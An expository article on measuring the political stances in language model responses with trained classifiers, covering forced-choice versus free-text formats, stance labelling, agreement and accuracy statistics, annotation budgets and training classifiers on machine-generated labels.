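# Scoring the opinions in language model outputs with trained classifiers: method, cost and limits

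## What it means to score a model's opinions with a classifier

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write about almost any subject, including contested ones like abortion, taxation and immigration. Researchers measure the opinions in that writing because a widely used chatbot whose answers lean one way could shift its readers' views. In one common method, researchers collect thousands of free-text answers, label a small part of them by hand, and train a second, usually smaller model to label the rest. This second model, called a classifier, assigns each text a category, such as "for" or "against". The researchers then count the answers in each category to score where the first model stands.

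The *evaluated model* is the model being measured, and a *response* is any piece of free text it writes. In this field, "opinion" is shorthand for a view expressed in a response. Scoring that view doesn't establish whether the model believes it.

### Why researchers moved away from questionnaires

A multiple-choice test is much easier to score, since a few lines of code can extract the chosen option. Much early work used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. The quiz converts the answers into a position on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

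Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, made the main case against this practice. They found twelve studies that had given the quiz to a language model, ten of which used prompts that forced the model to choose an option. When they stopped forcing a choice, all ten models they tested gave many answers that matched no option. The share ranged from about a quarter for the most compliant model, a version of Mistral, to all answers for three of the four GPT versions. Two annotators read 100 of these invalid answers. They found that 95 included some statement that the model could not express an opinion, but only 6 were refusals. Of the 100, 63 argued both sides of the proposition and 22 argued one side. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, had seen the same thing on a smaller scale. ChatGPT mostly refused when asked directly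 for political opinions, but gave a direct answer about 80% of the time when told to pick an option.

Forced answers can change with the wording of the prompt, which weakens the argument in some earlier studies that forcing reveals a lean hidden by the model's trained politeness. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, its position on the chart moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

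In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues asked for free text, such as a blog post on the proposition, and still told the model to take a clear stance, so that only the format differed. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition moved the other way. Acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire contains, would produce this pattern, but so would a general tendency to disagree in free text. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry in language models, adds open-text responses to its multiple-choice items because of acquiescence bias. Free-text answers also changed with the wording of the request. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 propositions in free text, compared with 23 in multiple choice.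 Röttger and colleagues therefore advise making "local" claims, tied to the setting of the test, whatever the format.

Those models are no longer current, and later evidence is mixed. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) used open-ended sentence stems and got balanced lists of perspectives, with partisan scores close to the centre but not exactly on it. This suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may come from their forced-answer format. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave a Swiss policy questionnaire to 66 models and found the same left lean. It then put 48 real Swiss referenda to nine of the leading models and found them centrist, with two voting No on 83–94% of proposals from either side. Both the questionnaire and the referenda require fixed answers, so part of the problem lies in what the questions ask, and changing the format would not remove it.

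*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) tested seven models for geopolitical bias and found that letting them reason at length before answering did not change the direction of the bias in six of them. The seventh was close to neutral both times. This is a weak test of free text, because nearly every run still ended in a choice between two lettered options. *BiAxisBias* (2026) separates free text from forced choice more clearly by asking for a selection and a written rationale in the same response and having three judges code the rationale's stance. *GYROval* (2026) reports that studies disagree even about the direction of the format's effect. In one, the lean gave way to near-random answers after correction for option order. In another, cultural alignment was stronger without the options. A third found roughly consistent results between formats.

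A questionnaire does not always mislead, but nobody can tell beforehand when it will. The stronger argument for scoring free text is that it is what people read. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* gives this reason for building an open-ended evaluation, arguing that multiple-choice questions cover only a small part of everyday use.

### What the reader of a response has to find

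Prose has no option to read off. Something has to go through each response and decide where it stands, and that requires a definition.

*Stance* is the position a text takes, for, against or neutral, towards a named *target*: an issue, statement, person or policy. The definition comes from work on social media, mainly *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016). The text need not mention the target. In one of the paper's examples, a tweet calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate, and a reader can infer a stance against Donald Trump. A stance label is meaningful only with its target, and the target's wording matters, because a tweet in favour of "legalization of abortion" is against the "pro-life movement".

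Stance is easy to confuse with sentiment, the overall positive or negative tone of a text. Take a national cap on rents as the target, and two invented responses:

- "It is a disgrace that pensioners lose the homes they have lived in for forty years. The misery has gone on long enough, and a cap would stop it."
- "Our cities are thriving, builders are doing wonderful work, and they will keep doing it as long as nobody freezes rents."

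The first is bleak in tone but supports the cap, while the second is cheerful but opposes it, so a sentiment program would get both stances wrong. Mohammad and colleagues labelled the same tweets for stance and sentiment, and found that knowing the sentiment helps a classifier predict stance but is not enough on its own.

The two responses also differ in *value content*, the values a text expresses or appeals to, whether or not it names them. The one about pensioners appeals to security, and the one about builders appeals to achievement and freedom from interference. Texts that take the same stance can also appeal to different values. One argument for the cap could rest on tradition and another on equality, and a classifier that scores only stance would put both in the same category.

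A third invented response reads, "As an AI, I don't hold opinions. Rent caps protect tenants from sudden increases, and many cities have found them workable. Some economists worry about supply, though exemptions for new buildings may address this." It opens as a refusal and then covers both sides, but it follows its only objection with a possible answer, so a careful reader might well call it mildly for rent caps. Another would call it neutral, and a third would call it a refusal because of its opening sentence. In Röttger and colleagues' sample of 100 invalid answers, the two annotators disagreed on 18, and in 10 of those one saw a refusal and the other did not.

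Stance labelling gives little help with texts that argue both sides. Mohammad and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of their tweets were recognisably neutral, so they merged "neutral" and "no clue to the stance" into a single class. This loses almost no information for tweets, but chatbots often give deliberately balanced responses, which the merged class would group with off-topic ones. Later label schemes make finer distinctions. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), for example, has separate labels for "mostly" one-sided responses and for refusals.

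### From prompts to a score

The whole procedure has eight steps.

1. **Prompt.** Researchers write the questions, preferably in several wordings, since a single wording can shift the result.
2. **Collect.** They run every prompt through the evaluated model, often more than once, and store the responses.
3. **Sample.** They draw a small part of the responses for people to read, spread over prompts and models.
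4. **Label.** Annotators give each sampled response a stance, following written instructions. Some of these labelled responses stay out of training and form the *gold standard*.
5. **Train.** The remaining labelled responses serve as examples, to which the researchers fit the classifier's weights.
6. **Check.** They compare the classifier's labels with the gold standard.
7. **Apply.** The classifier labels everything that nobody has read. Some researchers set a *confidence threshold*, a probability below which they discard a response instead of accepting its label.
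8. **Aggregate.** The labels become a score. A simple one is the share of responses for the target minus the share against, which runs from −1 to 1.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, carried out all eight on 88,110 responses from eleven models.

Three kinds of model can label the outputs. A *trained classifier* is a model whose weights researchers have fitted to labelled examples of the task. A *zero-shot classifier* gets no labelled examples of the task and relies on what it learned from another task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A *prompted judge* is a general language model given written labelling instructions; Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 this way for their blog posts. Only the trained classifier needs the fifth step, but all three need the sixth.

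### How good is the reader?

Suppose the gold standard holds 100 responses about the rent cap. Annotators put 75 of them against, 15 for and 10 neutral. The classifier labels the same 100, with this result:

| Annotators' label | Classifier: against | Classifier: for | Classifier: neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 73 | 1 | 1 | 75 |
| For | 2 | 12 | 1 | 15 |
| Neutral | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
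| Total | 80 | 16 | 4 | 100 |

The classifier agrees with the annotators on 73 + 12 + 2 = 87 responses, an accuracy of 87%, but it identifies only two of the ten neutral responses (bottom row).

*Recall* is the share of the responses in a class that the classifier labels correctly. For neutral, it found 2 out of 10, so recall is 0.20. *Precision* is the share of its labels for a class that are right. It labelled four responses neutral and two of them were, so precision is 0.50. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either one is low. It is 0.29 for neutral, 0.94 for "against" and 0.77 for "for". *Macro F1* is the plain average of these three scores, 0.67. Each class counts equally, however rare, so the low score for neutral lowers the average.

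Accuracy most overstates a classifier's quality when one class dominates. A program that printed "against" for every response would score 75% here, with a macro F1 of 0.29. Real data can be just as unbalanced. When Röttger and colleagues checked GPT-4 on 200 hand-labelled responses, 158 disagreed with the proposition, 32 agreed and 10 did neither, so a program that always printed "disagree" would have scored 79%. GPT-4 scored 99% and 100% on responses from the two evaluated models, but only ten responses tested how it handles the "neither" class. That class matters most in a free-text study, because a questionnaire with no neutral option would have missed those answers.

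The gold standard needs a check of its own, because annotators disagree. The usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*, the agreement between two annotators corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the columns of the table held a second annotator's labels instead of the classifier's, the two annotators would agree on 87% of the responses. But one uses "against" 75% of the time and the other 80%, so they would often agree even if both labelled at random in those proportions. Chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.16 + 0.10 × 0.04, or about 0.63. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is 0.65.

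Röttger and colleagues report a closely related statistic, Fleiss' kappa, for both of their labelling tasks. It was 0.93 for the blog posts, where the prompt had demanded a clear stance, and 0.66 for sorting the invalid answers into both sides, one side, refusal or none of these. The tasks had different labels, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits the rent-cap example, in which people agree less about hedged answers than about plainly stated ones.

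### The first classifiers on model text

Researchers began to run trained classifiers over language model output around 2019, with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that continued the text it was given. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to score how favourably a sentence presents a demographic group. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to political ideology in *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, and a journal version followed in 2022.

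Their classifier was XLNet, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned on about 120,000 news articles from ten American outlets. The researchers labelled each article liberal or conservative according to its outlet's leaning in a Pew Research Center survey. They removed the outlets' names so that the classifier could not rely on them, and kept only the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each article to match the length of the GPT-2 samples. The classifier gave any text a score between 0 (liberal) and 1 (conservative), and reached an F1 of 0.984 on news.

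Liu and colleagues then had GPT-2 complete openings such as "I am from [state]. I think", with different states, first names or political topics in the blank. Their *indirect bias* is the distance between the distribution of scores for one group of keywords, such as the Republican-voting states, and the distribution for all keywords of that type. Zero means that the keyword makes no difference. Among topics, indirect bias was 4.27 for immigration and 0.66 for healthcare. *Direct bias* uses openings that name a party or candidate, and is the absolute difference between the indirect bias under liberal openings and under conservative ones. Indirect bias does not show which way the text leans, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and neither does direct bias, because it is an absolute value. The classifier's labels are needed to find the direction. Faulborn and colleagues cite the 2022 version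 of Liu and colleagues' paper for the finding that GPT-2 leaned liberal.

Because this classifier has only two classes, it reintroduces the forced choice at the scoring stage. GPT-2 could generate any text, but the classifier had to place every text on a scale from liberal to conservative. A score of 0.5 could mean that the text was balanced, that it was apolitical, or that the classifier could not reliably assign it to either class.

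The larger weakness is that Liu and colleagues had no ideology labels for GPT-2's own sentences, so they could not tell how often the classifier scored those correctly. Its F1 of 0.984 was measured on news articles. Their main aim was to reduce bias by steering GPT-2 as it generated text, and they asked 170 crowdworkers to rate the results for bias on a seven-point scale. By the classifier's measure, steering with a second classifier was clearly the best method. It cut average indirect bias from 1.31 to 0.34, while a method based on word lists cut it to 0.63. The crowdworkers, however, rated the word-list texts slightly less biased, at 4.15 against 4.25 for the classifier-steered texts and 4.72 for unsteered GPT-2. These ratings neither refute nor confirm the classifier's scores, because the crowdworkers judged how biased each text was rather than which political side it favoured.

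## Labelling the responses and what it costs

Liu and colleagues took their labels from the known leanings of news outlets. Text generated by a language model has no such labels, so someone has to read and label it. Sheng and colleagues did this for GPT-2 two years earlier, on a scale small enough that their decisions are easy to follow.

### The regard classifier

Sheng and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-2 wrote less favourably about some groups of people than about others. Sentiment programs measured this poorly. Two popular ones rated a sentence about somebody who "worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. The researchers therefore defined *regard* as whether a sentence leads people to perceive a demographic group positively, neutrally or negatively. The sentence "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard for XYZ. Regard is similar to stance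 towards the group.

They wrote ten sentence openings, five about respect ("XYZ was known for") and five about occupation ("XYZ worked as"), and replaced "XYZ" with each of six groups (women, men, Black, White, gay and straight people) to make 60 prompts. For each prompt they drew three continuations that VADER, a rule-based sentiment program, rated positive and three that it rated negative, 360 sentences in all. They then put "XYZ" back in place of the group, so that annotators could not react to the group itself, and had three people label every sentence.

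The annotators had six options: positive, negative, no impact, mixed because the sentence contains both good and bad, mixed because large groups of people would judge it in opposite ways, and nonsensical. The guidelines covered some hard cases. For example, "XYZ was fired" changes regard because it usually reflects something XYZ did, while "XYZ was laid off" usually does not. Annotators were to choose the answer most people would agree with, even if they disagreed themselves.

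Agreement over all six options was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49. Counting only the positive, negative and neutral labels raised it to 0.67. The researchers gave each sentence its majority label and kept the 302 sentences labelled positive, negative or neutral. They used 212 for training, 60 for development and 30 for testing. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on the training sentences. It reached 78% accuracy on respect sentences and 79% on occupation sentences, more than 20 points above the alternatives. They then ran it over 500 new sentences for each combination of group and context. GPT-2 wrote more negatively about Black and gay people in both contexts, about men in the respect sentences and about women in the occupation sentences.

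Thirty test sentences are very few. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* texts is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here comes to 15 percentage points either way. A much larger check followed in Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*. They collected three human labels for each of 2,400 GPT-2 sentences, many of them steered towards positive or negative content, and compared a subset with the labels of an improved classifier, a majority vote of three BERT models:

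| Human label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| No impact | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Positive | 0.84 | 0.65 |

Recall divided by precision gives the number of labels the classifier hands out for each one that it should. For negative regard that is 1.26, and for positive regard 0.77. The classifier therefore made GPT-2 look harsher than the annotators judged it to be, which an accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. (The same paper re-checked it on a dialogue model.)

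### Which classes to offer

Sheng and colleagues dropped 58 of their 360 sentences because the majority label was mixed or nonsensical, or there was no usable majority. In the 2020 study, 1,528 of 7,200 annotations, about a fifth, fell outside positive, negative and no impact. A classifier trained without such sentences still has to give them one of its three labels when they appear in new text. The problem is bigger for chatbots, which often give balanced answers or refuse to answer.

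How refusals and balanced answers are counted can change the final score substantially. Suppose that of 100 responses on one issue, 40 are for, 20 against, 25 balanced and 15 refusals. The share for minus the share against is 0.20 if all 100 count, 0.24 without the refusals, and 0.33 without the balanced answers as well. All three figures are defensible, but a researcher who has put refusals and balanced answers in one "neutral" class can no longer calculate the 0.24. Because splitting a class after annotation is expensive, it makes sense to give annotators more classes than the classifier will use and merge them later. *IssueBench*, for instance, uses a five-point scale for stance.

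*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark of language models' political stances, draws several of these distinctions. Under its guidelines for studying disagreements between stance methods, annotators judge whether a response agrees or disagrees only weakly, hesitantly or with qualifications, and separately whether it avoids taking a position. They also judge whether the stance concerns the target or an action. If a response approves of a minister but rejects the minister's bill, two careful annotators could give it opposite labels unless they are told whether to judge the stance on the minister or on the bill.

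Unrelated answers also need a class. *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025), a benchmark for contradictions between political statements, uses the classes "consistent", "inconsistent" and "unrelated". It measures agreement on these with a version of Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected statistic, that treats every disagreement as equally serious. For its finer scheme of five ordered classes, it uses a version that penalises distant disagreements more. The same choice arises for stance. Confusing "for" with "against" is a much worse mistake than confusing "for" with "mostly for", but plain Cohen's kappa counts them the same. Refusals don't belong on that scale, so it is sensible to report one agreement figure for refusal against everything else and a separate, order-sensitive figure for the stances.

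Annotators agree less when the labelling scheme is finer, as the regard labels show, and each class needs enough examples of its own. If 4% of responses are refusals, a sample of 250 contains about ten to split between training and testing.

### Which responses to label

A simple random sample represents the whole collection but wastes effort when most responses look alike. Stratified sampling groups the responses by features such as issue, prompt wording, language and evaluated model, and draws a set number from each group. Sheng and colleagues went further and used VADER to balance likely positive and negative sentences. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) sampled news sentences to label for biased wording. Earlier work had found bias in only about one news sentence in ten, so they ran an existing classifier over roughly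 400,000 sentences and picked equal numbers of probably biased and probably neutral ones, balanced across outlets from the political left to the right.

This is a good way to find rare classes for training, but in a test set it distorts the result unless the researcher corrects for it. Suppose 90% of the collected responses are plainly worded and 10% are hedged, and a classifier is right on 95% of the plain ones and 60% of the hedged ones. A test set with equal numbers of both gives an accuracy of 77.5%. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. Sheng and colleagues' 30 test sentences were artificially balanced (9 negative, 11 neutral and 10 positive), so the classifier's 78–79% accuracy on them does not describe its accuracy on GPT-2's ordinary output.

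In *active learning*, the researcher trains a first classifier on a few labels, asks people to label the texts it is least certain about, and retrains it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *CoAnnotating*, used uncertainty to divide labelling between people and ChatGPT. They asked ChatGPT about each text in seven wordings and sent the texts with the most inconsistent answers to people. This inconsistency predicted ChatGPT's mistakes better than its self-reported confidence did. On one set of news topics, dividing the work this way cut the labelling cost by a third without reducing the quality of the trained classifier. However the training texts are chosen, the gold standard should still come from a random or properly weighted sample, because a test made up of difficult cases measures performance only on those cases.

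Researchers also have to decide what annotators see next to the response. *ConStance* (2017), a study of tweets about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, varied the background information shown with each tweet, because different contexts can bias annotators in different ways. Annotators need to see the prompt, because an answer that begins "Yes, for several reasons" is unclear without the question. They don't need the name of the evaluated model, and hiding it helps keep it from influencing their labels, which was also the purpose of Sheng and colleagues' "XYZ".

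### Who labels, and what a disagreement means

Some projects use crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In others, the researchers train students or label the responses themselves. Crowd workers' labels need quality controls. For example, Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation*, accepted only US workers with a "Masters" qualification and a good approval record, and let nobody label more than a fifth of the tweets in a task. Even so, GPT-3.5, given no examples, matched trained students' labels more often than these workers did, by about 25 percentage points on average. That is a reason to prefer trained annotators for the gold standard, though the students' labels defined what counted as correct.

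When annotators disagree, researchers have to choose a final label or leave the text out. Sheng and colleagues took a majority vote. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), a master's student and one of the paper's authors labelled 200 documents for stance, and the one with more experience in political science settled their disagreements. This is quick, but the final label on every disputed document is then one person's view. Alizadeh and colleagues calculated accuracy only on texts where both annotators had agreed, which removes the hardest cases. If annotators dispute a fifth of the responses, and a classifier is right on 90% of the agreed ones but only 60% of the disputed ones, it scores 90% by this method and 84% on the full set.

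All these procedures treat disagreement as a fault to repair. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. Better design or weighting can reduce the kind caused by overlapping classes, poor material, restrictive guidelines or unreliable annotators. Disagreement along lines of party, race or gender reflects real differences in judgement, which no redesign will remove. The study used about 82,000 ratings of political images from 5,575 American adults. Sirotkina argues that averaging such ratings favours whichever group dominates the annotator pool.

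For text, the evidence is mixed on whether annotators' politics affect their labels. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (Luo and colleagues, 2020) recorded the politics of 400 Mechanical Turk workers who judged whether sentences agreed or disagreed with a position on the climate. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024) summarises the result as showing that political affiliation can significantly shape how people label political stances. *DpgMedia2019* (2019), a dataset of Dutch news articles, found no significant difference between left-leaning and right-leaning annotators in their ratings of partisanship, although those who called themselves extreme right chose the label "right" much more often. More than half of the Dutch ratings were "non-partisan", which may have left less to disagree about.

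Luo and colleagues addressed this by estimating the text's stance and the annotator's bias separately. Roughly, each text *i* has a stance *qᵢ* on a scale from disagree to agree, each annotator *j* has a bias *wⱼ*, and the two together determine how likely the annotator is to choose "disagree", "neutral" or "agree". If a combined score above 1 usually produces "agree", a text with a stance of 0.5 tends to get "agree" from an annotator with a bias of 0.8 and "neutral" from one with a bias of 0. Because each annotator labels many texts, the model can estimate their bias and remove it from the estimate of *qᵢ*.

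A majority vote doesn't correct for a political lean in the annotator pool, and adding annotators makes the problem worse. Suppose 70% of the pool leans left and 30% leans right, and the left-leaning annotators read a certain kind of hedged response as neutral while the right-leaning ones read it as supportive. With one annotator per response, 70% of the labels are "neutral". With a majority vote among three annotators the share rises to 78%, and with five it rises to 84%. The labels look more consistent as the reading of nearly a third of the pool disappears from them. A classifier trained on these labels can then score very well against a gold standard labelled by the same pool.

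A researcher can also train the classifier on the spread of labels instead of the majority label. In ordinary training, the loss for a text is −Σ *pₖ* log *qₖ*, where *qₖ* is the probability that the classifier gives to class *k*, and *pₖ* is 1 for the majority label and 0 for the others. If three of five annotators chose "neutral" and two chose "for", the researcher can set *p* to 0.6 and 0.4 instead. The loss is then lowest when the classifier reproduces that split, rather than when it is certain of "neutral". Sirotkina notes that this takes a one-line change in existing software. Majority voting persists mainly because annotation platforms and the usual procedures are designed for a single label.

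Sirotkina's taxonomy reserves single labels for factual coding and recommends keeping the whole distribution of labels for evaluative tasks such as sentiment and framing. Stance lies somewhere between. A response that calls for abolishing rent caps is against them, whoever reads it, but readers' politics could affect how they label hedged and balanced responses. *Misleading through Inconsistency* recorded the politics of its eleven annotators: five placed themselves on the left or rather to the left, three in the middle and three rather to the right. At a minimum, researchers can do the same and calculate the opinion score once with each side's labels. If the two scores differ by more than the gap between the evaluated models, the comparison depends on who did the labelling.

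### How many labels are enough

Barberá, Boydstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Text Classification of News Articles*, compared ways to spend a fixed labelling budget on newspaper coverage of the economy, and recommended labelling more texts once each rather than fewer texts several times. If annotators independently get a two-way choice right 85% of the time, 1,000 labels can cover 1,000 texts with 85% correct labels, or 333 texts with three labels each and about 94% correct majority labels. Random mistakes partly cancel out over a training set, and the extra 667 texts add new wordings. This argument applies only to training data. In a gold standard, each wrong label either counts a correct classification as an error or hides a real error, and researchers need a second annotator to calculate agreement.

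Alizadeh and colleagues recommend labelling 250 to 500 texts and using half for training and half for testing. They fine-tuned five language models on political tweets and news articles, with training sets of 50 to 1,500 texts. GPT-3.5 improved fastest. Its accuracy rose by 15.7% on average with 50 examples and by 19.1% with 100. FLAN-T5 XL, an open model from Google, gained 7.7% and 12.4%. The first LLaMA model got worse on some tasks before recovering at around 250 examples. They therefore advised using 50 training texts for GPT-3.5 and 250 for open models. Those models are now outdated, but newer ones still need to be tested on labelled data.

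Smaller classifiers need more labels. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, trained BERT on human labels for 14 social-science tasks, each a yes-or-no question. Increasing the number of labels from 250 to 1,000 raised median accuracy only from 89% to 92%, but it raised the median F1 score for the "yes" class from 0.34 to 0.62. On average only 16% of the texts belonged to that class, so 250 labels contained about 40 examples of it. The number of examples in the rarest class that matters is therefore more useful for planning than the total number of labels. Faulborn and colleagues used 1,320 labels for their stance classifier.

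The test half also needs enough responses to measure performance, both overall and for each class. At an accuracy of 85%, 125 test responses give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points and 250 give about 4. But if only ten of those responses are neutral, a recall of 50% for the neutral class has a margin of about 30 points. Showing that a classifier recognises balanced answers therefore requires collecting more of them.

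### Prices, and a worked budget

In 2020, Sheng and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.04 to label a sentence, which they expected to take 15 seconds, a rate of $9.60 an hour. At that price, labelling 1,000 sentences three times each would cost $120. In 2024, Pangakis and Wolken estimated that labelling 1,000 tweets would cost $124 with crowd workers, $187 with trained assistants and $15 with GPT-4. Both human estimates assume pay of $15 an hour, but the crowd estimate covers three labels per tweet at ten seconds each, while the assistant estimate covers one label at 45 seconds.

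Their price for GPT-4 depends heavily on how many texts go into each request. They also estimated that labelling all 6.2 million tweets in one study, ten per request, would cost $8,990, or only $1.45 per 1,000. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested larger batches by giving 3,962 tweets to eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in batches of 1 to 1,000. With up to 100 tweets per request, six of the eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and costs fell by more than 80% because the instructions are sent only once per batch. Two small OpenAI reasoning models lost 27 to 36 points on very large batches. Asking for up to ten labels per tweet in one request also did little harm, except with the smallest OpenAI model. Pipal and colleagues estimated that combining requests would cut the cost of giving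 100,000 tweets four labels each from about $337 to less than $50 with a mid-priced model.

| Source and year | Labeller | Labels per text | Cost of 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues, 2020 | Crowd workers | 3 | $120 |
| Pangakis and Wolken, 2024 | Crowd workers | 3 | $124 |
| Pangakis and Wolken, 2024 | Trained assistants | 1 | $187 |
| Pangakis and Wolken, 2024 | GPT-4 | 1 | $15 |
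| Pipal and colleagues, 2026 | Mid-priced model, one tweet and one question per request | 1 | $0.84 |
| Pipal and colleagues, 2026 | The same, in batches of 25 with four questions | 1 | Under $0.13 |

The last two rows show Pipal and colleagues' totals divided by four, which gives the price of one label per tweet. Their test of stance was the weakest part of the study, because only 35 of the 783 tweets with a stance label were in favour and the two human annotators agreed with a kappa of only 0.63.

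All these prices are for short texts, but chatbot responses often run to several hundred words. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 400-word response takes 100 seconds to read, so two minutes is a reasonable assumption for reading and labelling it. Labelling 50 responses for each of the 212 political issues in *IssueBench* would mean 10,600 responses, or about 353 hours of work for each annotator. With two annotators each paid $15 an hour, labelling would cost $1 per response.

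If each language and each evaluated model gets its own set of labels, the bill multiplies:

| Design | Responses | Hours per annotator | Two annotators at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language, one model | 10,600 | 353 | $10,600 |
| Three languages, one model | 31,800 | 1,060 | $31,800 |
| One language, five models | 53,000 | 1,767 | $53,000 |
| Three languages, five models | 159,000 | 5,300 | $159,000 |

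The bottom row amounts to roughly three years of full-time work for each annotator, and it leaves out annotator training, settling disagreements and platform fees. That much labelling would still give only a rough check on any single issue. Even if all fifty responses on an issue were used for testing and none for training the classifier, a measured accuracy of 85% would have a margin of error of ten points.

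Hardly anyone would pay for this, but a cheaper design pools 1,000 training responses from all languages and models and adds a gold standard of 100 responses for each of the 15 combinations of model and language. Labelling these 2,500 responses costs $2,500. This is enough to show whether the classifier does worse on one model or language than on another, but not whether it fails on particular issues, because each combination has fewer than one test response per issue. The cheaper design therefore depends on the classifier working on issues for which it has few or no labels.

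A language model could label the same 10,600 responses for about $15. This assumes responses of 500 tokens, instructions of 2,300 tokens (the length Pipal and colleagues used for four questions), and the price they list for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, $0.50 per million input tokens. Sending 25 responses per request would cut the cost to about $3. But Pipal and colleagues tested only short English tweets, so their results don't show whether accuracy would hold up with 25 long answers in one request.

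### Training on labels written by a language model

Because the prices differ so much, many researchers would like to use a language model to label the training data for a small classifier. In this method, called knowledge distillation, the large model is the "teacher" and the classifier that learns to reproduce its labels is the "student". The student is cheap to run over millions of texts, and its weights stay fixed, whereas a company can change or withdraw the teacher.

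Pangakis and Wolken tested the idea on their 14 tasks. They used datasets from password-protected archives, so that GPT-4 was unlikely to have met the human labels during its own training. For each task they adjusted the instructions on 250 human-labelled texts, had GPT-4 label 1,000 more, trained students on those, and tested them on another 1,000 human-labelled texts. These are the medians for BERT, next to GPT-4 itself:

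| Labels used for training | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 human | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 human | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 from GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| None (GPT-4 labels the test texts directly) | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

Pangakis and Wolken conclude that the two kinds of training label give comparable results. That holds for BERT, but the loss was larger for two related models, from 0.64 to 0.54 for DistilBERT and from 0.55 to 0.42 for RoBERTa. More important for opinion scores, the errors shift towards false positives. Students trained on GPT-4's labels find more of the "yes" texts but also wrongly mark many more texts as "yes", just as GPT-4 does. The researchers found that GPT-4 often marked a text "yes" if it was even loosely connected with the category. For example, it marked speeches as being about immigration because they mentioned a foreign country.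 Students learn these errors too, and Pangakis and Wolken warn that training on a teacher's labels would magnify its biases instead of offsetting them.

Horych and colleagues got a more encouraging result on a larger scale. Their task was to detect lexical bias, meaning slanted word choice, in news sentences. Three fairly small open models labelled each sentence, using up to eight similar examples from a pool of 100 human-labelled ones, and the majority label was kept. After balancing, the dataset, Anno-lexical, had 48,330 sentences, about 34,000 of them for training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the training sentences and compared it with a RoBERTa trained on about 3,000 expert-labelled sentences. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance.

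On the test part of the expert dataset, the three teachers scored 0.57, 0.59 and 0.61, and their majority vote scored 0.64. The student scored 0.66, better than the labels it had learned from. This is possible because some of the teachers' mistakes are random, and a student trained on thousands of examples learns the regular pattern more than the random mistakes. The classifier trained on human labels scored slightly higher, at 0.68, but the test came from the same source as its training data. On a second dataset, new to both, the student scored 0.21 and the classifier trained on human labels 0.17, both too low to be much use.

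Much of this success came from the quantity of labels. With only 3,000 machine-labelled sentences the student's score fell to 0.64, and it took roughly eleven times as many machine labels to come close to the human ones. The student was also less stable. When Horych and colleagues swapped one minority for another in a sentence, its label stayed the same in 85% of tests, against 90% for the human-trained classifier. A classifier for political opinions should not change its label because a text names a different group, so this test is worth including in any study that relies on machine-written labels. The student was much better at detecting inserted loaded words, passing 66% of those tests against 41%. Stronger teachers might make the student more stable. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 0.68 and 0.83 on the expert data, but the researchers left it out because of its cost, and prices have fallen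 a great deal since.

Labelling stance may be harder to delegate to a language model than labelling topic or word choice. Li and colleagues trained RoBERTa on tweets about abortion and got a macro F1 of 60.2 with human labels and 53.6 with labels from ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5 at the time. Replacing only a fifth of the human labels, those where ChatGPT was most consistent, lowered the score to 58.2. ChatGPT had trouble with sarcasm and with incomplete sentences that require a guess at the author's meaning. Chatbot responses contain little of either, and current models are much stronger, so the size of this loss is out of date.

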